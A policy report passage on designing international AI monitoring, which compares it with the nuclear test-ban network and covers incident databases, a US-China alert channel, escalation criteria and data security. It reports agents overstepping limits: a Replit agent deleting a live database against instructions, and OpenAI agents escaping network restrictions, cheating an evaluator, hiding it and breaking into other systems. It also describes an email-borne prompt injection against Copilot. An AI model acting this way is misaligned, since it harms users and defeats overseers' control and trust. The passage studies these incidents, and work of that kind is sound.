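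However, both states protect only the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a hidden training run would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. California's legislators removed contractors from the bill, and New York's final law has no whistleblower protection.

California's SB 53 also gives no protection to an employee who reports to an international monitoring body. It covers only reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Governments that joined a shared system could easily fix this by adding the body to the list of permitted recipients, although few would want their own military contractors to use this channel.

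### Reporting without punishment

Aviation deals with the fear of liability by waiving punishment for some mistakes that people report themselves. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

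A similar scheme for AI would suit near misses, which the state laws mostly don't cover. A company might report that a model had tried to leave its test environment and failed, and other developers could check their own tests for the same fault. The mandatory laws would still apply to serious harm, so nobody could escape responsibility for it by filing a report.

The reports would also need a common format, much as the test-ban stations need common calibration. Aviation investigators sort the causes of accidents into four levels, from the unsafe act to how the organisation works. Ezell and colleagues propose a comparable scheme for AI agents. It separates faults in the system, such as poor training data, from problems in its surroundings, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions, and from errors in the agent's reasoning. If all companies used these categories, a monitoring body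 could see whether the same kind of failure was appearing in several countries.

Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who wrote it because there are so many pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a detailed report could easily reveal which one wrote it. An international body with no power to punish might still seem a safer recipient than a regulator, unless it passed the full report to every member state, as the CTBTO does with its recordings, because the company's own regulator would then get a copy. Governments would have to give companies a credible promise not to use these reports as grounds for penalties.

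## What AI monitoring data do countries already share?

Most AI incident data shared between countries today comes from news reports, because regulators have no duty to pass companies' own reports on to other countries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that even within the EU, these reports go to different authorities, and nobody is responsible for combining or publishing them.

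The main arrangements between governments cover incidents, company policies and testing methods. The closest thing to a shared dataset on compute is Epoch AI's public estimates.

The test-ban network collects data continuously and independently of the state being observed, and gives all members equal access to it in a common format. Each existing AI arrangement has at most some of these four properties, and the one the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 has none so far.

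### Incidents in the news

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor groups news reports about the same event, then labels the event by type of harm, severity, place and who was affected. Anyone can read the results online.

In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defined a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

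*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that illustrate the difference between an incident and a hazard. The first is an incident in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, after repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. This would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions because there was no documented harm to any customer.

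The volunteer-run AI Incident Database is older and relies more on people. Volunteers collect public reports, many from the press, and editors group them into incidents. The database includes both alleged and confirmed harms, and a single entry may cover one victim or hundreds.

Both sources are open to every government, and events can be recorded in either without a company's permission. But both still depend partly on companies, because many news stories about AI incidents begin with an announcement by the company involved. Newspapers could report the intrusions of summer 2026 largely because the developers disclosed them.

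Mengesha and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, say that news-based databases also contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few gradual or widespread harms. A chatbot that slowly worsened the mental health of thousands of people in Indonesia would probably go unrecorded for a long time.

### Why the counts are hard to use

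The number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor is rising, but this doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The count depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harmful events per use × share of events that get reported

If recorded incidents double while AI use triples and reporting habits stay the same, harmful events per use have fallen by a third. To separate a change in the rate of harm from a change in use, an analyst needs usage figures, which usually only the companies have.

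Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it had 12, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Nearly all the increase must come from a few entries that describe large groups of people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A government that saw only the totals might conclude that chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

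Kumar and colleagues found a different problem when they built a registry of failures by AI agents. The share of records that involved actual harm depended on which sources they included. They searched 17 kinds of source and had 487 records after merging 115 duplicates. In 336 of those records, a generative AI system had itself acted, and 24 per cent of the 336 involved actual harm. One website supplied 75 of the 336, none of which involved actual harm. Excluding that website raises the figure to 31 per cent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent.

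An event can appear in several AI incident databases without being independently confirmed. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for example, relabels records from the AI Incident Database, so an event that appears in both may rest on the same newspaper article. Seismic stations, by contrast, each measure an explosion separately.

### A common form and a company questionnaire

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing what happened, what harm it caused and which system was involved. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that countries can adapt the framework to their own policies. This flexibility makes it easier to adopt but makes reports from different countries harder to compare. A country that adopts the framework still needs to find people who know about incidents and are willing to report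 them.

The G7's Hiroshima process collects information directly from companies. The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to go with it. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

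Twenty organisations took part in the first cycle. The OECD's analysis that September found that developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate risk, while tools for labelling AI-generated content were still at an early stage and used mostly by larger companies.

The companies' answers describe their policies and don't record events as a sensor would. A government could learn that a developer tests its models for hacking ability, but not that one of those models had recently broken into a computer. Companies choose whether to take part, and nobody audits their answers. The framework does give every state the same information in the same format, which most alternatives don't.

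### What the safety institutes exchange

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models, and an international network has linked these institutes since 2024. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were nine countries and the EU, and did not include China.

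The network mainly exchanges methods. Members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. This work is slow, but a shared system would need it, much as the test-ban network needed its early joint trials. The World Internet Conference explains that two testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different benchmarks or attack it in different ways.

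The institutes have better evidence than journalists because they can run the models themselves. But they test a model at particular moments, usually need the developer's cooperation, and don't have to share their results with every state.

China has its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. In a statement, the chair of a conference held at the same time called for technical monitoring and early warning of risks, but the statement didn't create a data-sharing system.

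### The US-China incident channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent had kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that China had not yet said whether it would accept. By the end of that week, Xi Jinping had visited Washington and the two governments had a deal.

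*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American and Chinese statements. The White House said the countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI incidents". Both statements also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers the channel in one sentence.

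In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing.

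A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent wanted alerts to be swift but gave no deadline. New York's law for AI developers, by comparison, will give companies 72 hours to report an incident.

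The presidents met again in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement might matter a good deal, but it doesn't settle the open questions about the channel.

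Before the deal, researchers had suggested answers to some of these questions. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that existing links such as the Beijing-Washington hotline and the Defense Telephone Link fall short in speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. Its examples of incidents include an AI system that malfunctions, criminals who steal a powerful model's weights, and a compromised system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. In each case, American officials would need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understood the technology.

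Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, favour a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. They think such arrangements survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

Unlike the test-ban network, the agreed channel would rely on each government choosing to alert one other government about incidents it knew of. A country that wanted to hide an incident could stay silent. But a government can pass on information that no newspaper has, possibly in time for the other side to act, so the channel could be useful in a crisis even if it contributed nothing to routine monitoring.

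### Which incidents should trigger an alert?

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) assesses the rules in force in April 2026 and proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. These criteria could fill one of the gaps. There are three possible outcomes: escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert so that others can prepare, or discard it.

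In a June 2026 case mentioned by EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Gomez and colleagues did not assess this case, but it is a good test of their criteria, which can be applied using the published facts.

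| Criterion | Australian case |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | Apparently not |
| 3. Did AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | Only the last might apply |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Possibly; other developers' models also entered outside systems during tests |
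| 5. Did it cause severe harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | No sign of it |
| 6. Does containing it require several countries? | Probably not, if OpenAI could stop the model itself |
| 7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others? | No sign of it |
| 8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger elsewhere? | Yes |

The case would probably lead to an alert because of the last criterion. But if investigators decided that OpenAI had lost control of its model, they would have to escalate the case at once under the third criterion, regardless of how much harm the model had done. This rule copies the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report even if there is only one case. Loss of control is harder to identify than smallpox, because two governments could argue for weeks about whether a model that got into a foreign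 computer system during a test was out of control.

The example also shows that a channel between two countries can leave out the country affected. The company was American and the affected system was Australian, so an alert sent to Beijing would not have reached Australia.

Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten other cases, classifying five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, credentials that let software log in to a service. The harm was small but could have been much greater.

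A Chinese-linked, state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code escalated immediately. Had the new channel existed, Washington would have had to consider warning Beijing about hackers whose state sponsor was probably China. A neutral body that sent the same data to every country would at least have spared Washington that decision, and it would also have warned the countries the hackers targeted.

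The discarded cases included Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets. Gomez and colleagues apply the military exclusions in current rules rather than proposing their own. An international system with the same exclusions would miss some of the incidents most likely to cause a crisis.

These tests show that the criteria can be applied to real events, but not that different governments would reach the same answers. The researchers both chose and judged the ten cases. In two cases, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm from chatbots, no single category of harm reached level 4 on the detailed scale. These two were escalated only because the researchers added many smaller harms together.

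The psychological cases also fit poorly into any system built around separate events, because there is no moment at which such an incident begins. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies should measure these harms continuously and raise an alarm when the rate rises well above its usual level, much as banks do with fraud. This part of their proposal most resembles the test-ban network's continuous recording. Companies would have to agree on what to measure and keep publishing the figures, whereas at present they release occasional studies.

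### Some countries report far more than others

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, compared how prepared 24 countries were for risks from advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most of the report's writers work at Chinese institutions, although one of the three project leaders is at Cambridge.

About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk. Only about a quarter (six countries) had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. So at least nine or ten countries watch for AI risks without a similarly stable way to report incidents.

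Even these figures probably overstate what countries do. The researchers chose countries partly because information about them was available, and 13 of the 24 are rich. They also gave credit for work by companies and research institutions, not just for laws. Mengesha and colleagues used a stricter test and found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents.

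This makes pooled incident data risky to interpret. If France reports 50 incidents and Indonesia none, the obvious explanation is that France has a reporting law. A country could look safer by collecting less information. The test-ban network has gaps too, but its members know where the stations are and can calculate the largest explosion that could go undetected in each region. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for AI incidents.

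### The OECD's monitor comes closest

| Arrangement | Continuous collection | Independent of the party observed | Equal access for all states | Common format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Yes, once the news is out | Partly; many stories start with a company | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Partly; depends on volunteers | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Partly; some classifications are optional |
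| Hiroshima reporting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety institutes' network | No | Partly; institutes run tests but usually need access from developers | No | In development |
| US-China channel | No | No | No | None announced |

The OECD's monitor has the best claim to all four properties. It runs all the time, doesn't depend on governments volunteering information, and gives a small country the same data as the United States. Like the test-ban organisation, it leaves governments to decide what to do about an incident.

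The monitor has no sensors of its own, so it can record an incident only after a journalist has reported it, when it may be too late to contain. Users can read the news story but not the logs that would show what the model did. The monitor also has no systematic record of compute or training runs, so it could not show that a company had started a run above an agreed limit.

Governments could improve the monitor fairly cheaply by adding the reports they already receive from companies, with trade secrets removed, and describing them using the OECD's common framework. The monitor would then cover some incidents that never reach the press. But the reports would still come from the companies involved, and most would come from the few places that require reporting. China isn't a member of the OECD, so it would have to decide whether to contribute to a database run by an organisation in which it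 has no vote.

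## Should the body only pass on data, or also judge risk?

The test-ban treaty's negotiators deliberately left governments to decide what an event means, but they argued for months over how much analysis the data centre should do first. The designers of an AI monitoring system would have the same argument about data that are harder to interpret.

### Who judges under the test-ban treaty

UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations, explains that most delegations wanted governments to assess compliance because this takes political judgement. Some developing countries wanted the International Data Centre (IDC) to state openly when a violation had occurred, but they did not press the point for long.

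The real dispute was over whether the IDC should analyse the data. The United States wanted it only to process, compress and send out the data, and argued that if it did more, it would take over the states' responsibility to judge. Most other delegations objected that very few countries could analyse the data themselves. In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the American who led the talks on the IDC, circulated three options and presented the one closest to his government's position as the cheapest for the organisation. Other negotiators replied that it would be the most expensive for any country that wanted a full part in decisions, because that country would have to do its own analysis.

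Germany then publicly broke with Washington, and in May the United States accepted a compromise. The IDC would screen events by internationally agreed criteria, filter them by criteria that individual states chose, and give states some technical help. An AI body that only forwarded data would therefore follow the position the United States gave up rather than the treaty.

Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, on-site inspections follow a separate procedure with a strict timetable. Only a member state can request an inspection, and it must base the request on data from the monitoring network, its own lawfully obtained technical information, or both.

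| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General informs the state to be inspected |
| 24 hours after the request | The Director-General informs the Executive Council and all other members |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The state to be inspected replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Council votes; at least 30 of its 51 members must approve |
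| 6 days after the request | Inspectors arrive in the country |
| 25 days after approval | Inspectors report on progress; they continue unless 26 members vote to stop them |

The figure of 30 was a late compromise. The chair's draft required a simple majority, or 26 votes. China wanted two-thirds, or 34, because it feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it, and it threatened not to sign. Because the rule counts only votes in favour, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

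After an inspection, the inspectors report facts and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. The treaty therefore leaves the judgement to governments collectively rather than to the secretariat. The Council cannot exist until the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO currently supplies findings with no judging body above it partly because ratifications are missing.

### The case for copying it

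A government that expects accusations can join a system that only passes on data without giving foreign officials the power to rule against it. This mattered in 1996, when the five official nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan all wanted permanent seats on a Council that might one day judge them. The United States and China would probably be at least as wary of an AI secretariat that could declare one of their leading companies dangerous.

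Not having to give a verdict also protects the staff from political pressure. The treaty forbids them to take instructions from any government and bars governments from trying to influence them, but these rules are easier to keep when the staff don't issue verdicts. When the United States accused China of a nuclear test in February 2026, the head of the CTBTO could respond by reporting two measurements and a detection limit. If he had been required to rule on the accusation, he would have disappointed one of the two countries that owe the largest contributions to his budget.

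The third advantage is that no state has to accept another's conclusion. A government may have better intelligence than its neighbours, or less tolerance for risk. Governments also disagree far more about which AI capabilities are dangerous than about whether an explosion was nuclear, so a binding verdict on AI would offend more of them.

However, the argument that states will more readily accept a body that gives no verdicts is weaker than it looks. Withholding verdicts may be necessary to bring in the most powerful states, but the test-ban secretariat gives none, and the United States and China still have not ratified the treaty.

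### The case against

Seismologists answer a fairly definite question. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, so a government that knows an explosion was nuclear and who caused it also knows who broke the rule. An AI record can raise three questions: whether the cluster was training a model, whether the run was larger than the agreement allowed, and whether the resulting model is dangerous. A power meter may help answer the first, and chip counts and usage records may help answer the second. Answering the third requires testing the model.

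The strength of this objection depends on what the states have agreed. If they have agreed to limit FLOP, good enough data could show a violation without anyone judging the danger, so a body that only distributed data might suffice. But if they want early warning of dangerous capabilities, they would learn very little from power readings alone.

Unequal expertise is a problem under either kind of agreement. The test-ban treaty gives all members an equal right of verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities", but those capabilities still differ. More than 30 gigabytes of data a day pass between the stations, Vienna and the member states. The CTBTO acknowledges that some members lack the staff or equipment to set up a national data centre, the office that receives and analyses the data for a government. The treaty has 188 signatories, while the CTBTO's communications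 network connects more than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres.

In 2022, 26 years after the treaty opened for signature, the organisation launched a programme to close this gap. The CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes training in Vienna and equipment intended particularly for the least developed, landlocked and small island states. Participants from 12 countries took a course on seismic and acoustic data in 2024, and participants from 12 countries took another on radioactive particles. Brazil and Malaysia sent people to both, so even fairly large countries with their own scientists find the training useful.

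The gap would be wider in AI. Countries with earthquakes have their own reasons to employ seismologists, but far fewer have engineers who have run a large training cluster. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hubs, and notes that many states have no facilities for testing AI safety. If every government received the same raw logs, the United States and China would learn the most from them. Many other governments would have to ask an ally what the logs meant, so joining would give them little independence.

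Delay would also cost more than it does with nuclear tests, because AI keeps improving while governments argue. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a UN scientific panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. Over a six-month dispute, it would grow by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.8:

2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

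This argument supports getting an interpretation quickly, but not necessarily having a body that judges risk. Experts from many countries may take months to agree on a verdict, whereas a data centre can send out its first analysis within hours.

### Analysis without a verdict

The 1996 compromise shows that a centre can do much of the analysis and still leave the conclusion to states. Each state receives standard scores for every event. It can also have the IDC apply the state's own criteria automatically, at no charge, or ask IDC experts to help identify an event's source. The result of the experts' help counts as the state's own product, although every member may see it.

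A data centre for AI monitoring could work the same way. Each day it might send every member a table of sites, with their declared use, measured power and a score for how closely the load resembled training. Brazil could ask for an alert whenever a site declared for inference scored above 0.9 for three days, while Japan might prefer 0.99 for a week. Both would get an analysis that suited them without employing specialists in power measurement, and the centre would not have endorsed either threshold.

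An event that remains after the IDC's standard screening is unexplained rather than suspect. An AI centre could similarly screen out sites whose load matched their declared use and list the rest as unexplained. Governments would probably accept this list more readily than a list of suspects, even if both contained the same sites.

Operators can read agreed criteria and keep their activity just below the threshold. The criteria also go out of date, and updating them could be slow if they are written into the treaty or its protocol. Under the test-ban treaty, even a technical change to the protocol can take about 14 months: 60 days for the Director-General to evaluate it, 90 for the Council to consider it, 90 for members to object and 180 before it takes effect. The secretariat can change its operational manuals much faster, with the Council's approval. An AI agreement should therefore put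 its numerical thresholds in a manual, and only the rule about who may change them in the treaty.

### Triggers that need no accuser

The automatic inspections in the Uppsala proposal would go further. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want them because states have historically not used their right to demand a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected violator) when a great power backs the suspect. The test-ban treaty gives governments another reason to hesitate, because if the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and suspend its right to make further requests.

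The test-ban negotiators considered a similar system, which they called "red light", in which a requested inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. Iran proposed that stopping one should take three-quarters of the Council, which would have meant 39 of the eventual 51 members. Even under Iran's proposal, a state would have had to request the inspection. The final treaty uses a "green light" rule, under which the Council must vote to approve an inspection, but it switches to a red light rule once the inspectors are at work.

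Israel suggested that the secretariat should have the main right to request inspections, but for almost the opposite reason to the Uppsala researchers. It feared that hostile neighbours would keep demanding access to its nuclear site at Dimona, and hoped that a secretariat would ask less often. An automatic trigger could likewise produce more inspections or fewer, depending on its threshold, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting that threshold to later work. This is a large omission, because whoever sets the threshold makes much of the judgement in advance. China objected in 1996 even to inspections that 26 governments had approved, so it seems unlikely that China, or the United States, would readily accept inspections that no government had approved.

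### A separate body to assess risk

States could instead let one organisation distribute the data and another assess the risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, is a possible model for the assessment body. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Assembly chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates to serve from February 2026 to February 2029.

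The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets out the Panel's mandate, which is to write annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and shorter briefs on new issues. The Panel covers only non-military AI. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN has no power to review or approve their findings. The reports inform an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views but do not negotiate.

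So far the Panel has produced one preliminary report and one brief. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report came out on 1 July and covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights. The report warns that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief of 21 September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is closer to what a monitoring system would need. It describes how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee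 that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control, and offered options instead of recommendations.

OpenAI had acknowledged the incident in late July, according to *联合国人工智能小组评估美国智能体“越界”事件* (尚, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the state news agency Xinhua. The Panel's assessment came about two months later, which is fast for an international committee but slow compared with a training run. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research. A shared monitoring system could give the Panel evidence that companies had not selected. The Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

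The Panel has drawn political criticism even though it avoids making recommendations. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a fault in the models' goals rather than a failure of corporate oversight, which makes technical fixes look more important than legal liability. They also question the choice of case and call the Panel opaque. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, similarly objects that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it.

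These critics are commentators, not governments. Xinhua reported the September findings without objection, but the company at fault was American, so a brief about a Chinese laboratory would better test whether Beijing accepts the Panel's independence.

Keeping the two bodies separate would limit the damage if a government rejected an assessment. The government could denounce the experts and still have little reason to disconnect its meters, because the data centre would not have accused it of anything.

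### One record under three designs

Suppose a member state declares that a data centre with 50,000 chips does only inference. For 90 days, a trusted meter on the power supply records the kind of load that a large training run produces. If each chip delivered 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier examples, the site could have completed a run of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold:

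50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The meter can't show that it did, because some of the chips might have been idle or an unusual inference service might have produced the same rhythm.

If the body only passes on data, every state receives the declaration and the meter readings as they arrive. A few governments with the right experts might notice the mismatch within days, but most couldn't interpret the readings. One government would then have to accuse the host and, under the test-ban rules, find 30 votes for an inspection. The governments able to read the data might say nothing, because the host is an ally or because they would rather keep watching in secret. If a rival made the accusation, members who couldn't check it might simply vote with their allies. Even if the vote succeeded, inspectors might not arrive until six days after the request. Radioactive traces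 of an explosion can last for weeks, but an operator could copy a model elsewhere and delete the logs in an afternoon.

**Agreed criteria could trigger an alert automatically.** Suppose the rule is seven consecutive days of training-like load at a site declared for inference. On the eighth day, by which time the run could have reached about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, every state receives the readings and the same alert. The secretariat asks the host for an explanation and sends inspectors if the answer doesn't resolve the matter. No government has to accuse anyone. But an operator who knows the rule could avoid the alert by training for six days and pausing on the seventh, which would stretch a 90-day run to only about 105 days. A harmless service with a regular load pattern could also trigger the alert week after week, and these false alarms would make governments less willing to admit inspectors.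 If the host refused entry, the other states would still have to make a political decision about how to respond.

With **a separate assessment body**, every state would receive the data and, later, a report by experts who had questioned the operator, checked the chip records and, if the host allowed it, tested the model. They might conclude that training was very likely but that the model's hacking ability was unknown because the operator had withheld the model. Governments would decide how to respond. A country with no AI experts would learn more from this report than from either of the other designs. But if the experts started on the eighth day and took two months, like the UN Panel, they would report when about three-quarters of the run was complete. If the host called the site military, a body with the UN Panel's mandate couldn't assess it.

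States could combine the last two designs, with an alert in the second week and the experts' report later. The alert should not wait for the report, because early notice is a meter's main advantage over a committee. An automatic inspection would be the hardest part to negotiate, but states could leave it out at first and still receive the alerts.

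## How could the pooled data be kept confidential and secure?

Meter readings shared with every member state also reach the operator's rivals. The CTBTO seldom has this problem, but records of AI computing can expose a company's methods, its customers and any military work on the same cluster.

A chip register would also list buildings that an enemy might want to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Satellite analysts can already find many of the largest sites, so a register would mainly help an attacker find smaller ones and decide which buildings matter most.

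Secrets are hard to keep when many governments hold them. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the data in a given year, through a spy, a hacker or a careless official, and these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is:

20 recipients: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 per cent

188 recipients (the test-ban treaty's signatories): 1 − 0.99^188 ≈ 85 per cent

A government could also secretly pass the data to its own companies. A body that sends data to every state should therefore send only what its members could accept being published. If it keeps the more sensitive material in one central store, anyone who breaks in gets every country's secrets. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues raised both dangers for incident reporting, warning that reports could leak private data and that the reporting system could be attacked.

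### Why access can endanger the state being watched

Political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to find out. An agreement must give the watcher a good enough chance of catching a violation to make cheating unattractive. But it must not reveal so much that the watcher would gain more by using the information to attack, or to build up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. If p is the probability that monitoring detects secret arming, both conditions hold when:

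lowest p that deters cheating ≤ p ≤ highest p that is safe for the watched state

When the lower limit is above the upper one, no level of monitoring can meet both, even though both states would be better off with an agreement. Sometimes the watcher can reach the lower limit with its own satellites and spies, and needs no access. If access revealed only whether a state was complying, then in the model the two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

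Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of their cases. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors had to search the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question the security office that both concealed his weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. Governments could make the same mistake about a country that refuses to share its data-centre logs.

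Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open docks, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspections could have verified a limit on aircraft. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. A large AI data centre is as conspicuous as a battleship under construction, but outsiders find its civilian and military uses as hard to tell apart as those of an aircraft factory.

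The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. American officials later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Designers of AI monitoring would like a similar device.

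The three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the conflict is common. Their theory covers only military advantage, but with AI, companies would have their own reasons to oppose access, and they can lobby governments that might otherwise have accepted it.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

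Daley argues that AI turns this trade-off into a feedback loop. A state that fears what a rival could infer from its data will share less of it. The missing data leave more doubt about whether the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

AI can speed up the extraction of sensitive information from the pooled data, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of readings can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. States also have to consider future software, since a rival could store today's data and analyse them again in five years.

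Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help, because a state that sees more from outside needs less access. But Daley argues that better analysis reduces both the amount of data a watcher needs and the amount the other side can safely share. Agreement becomes harder only if the amount that can be safely shared falls faster than the amount needed, and Daley measures neither. His claim that better monitoring can make agreement harder is plausible, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

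Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley also wants tests of how much information leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources. He regards it as conjecture that any such system would hold up against a determined government.

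### What a rival could infer from a power log

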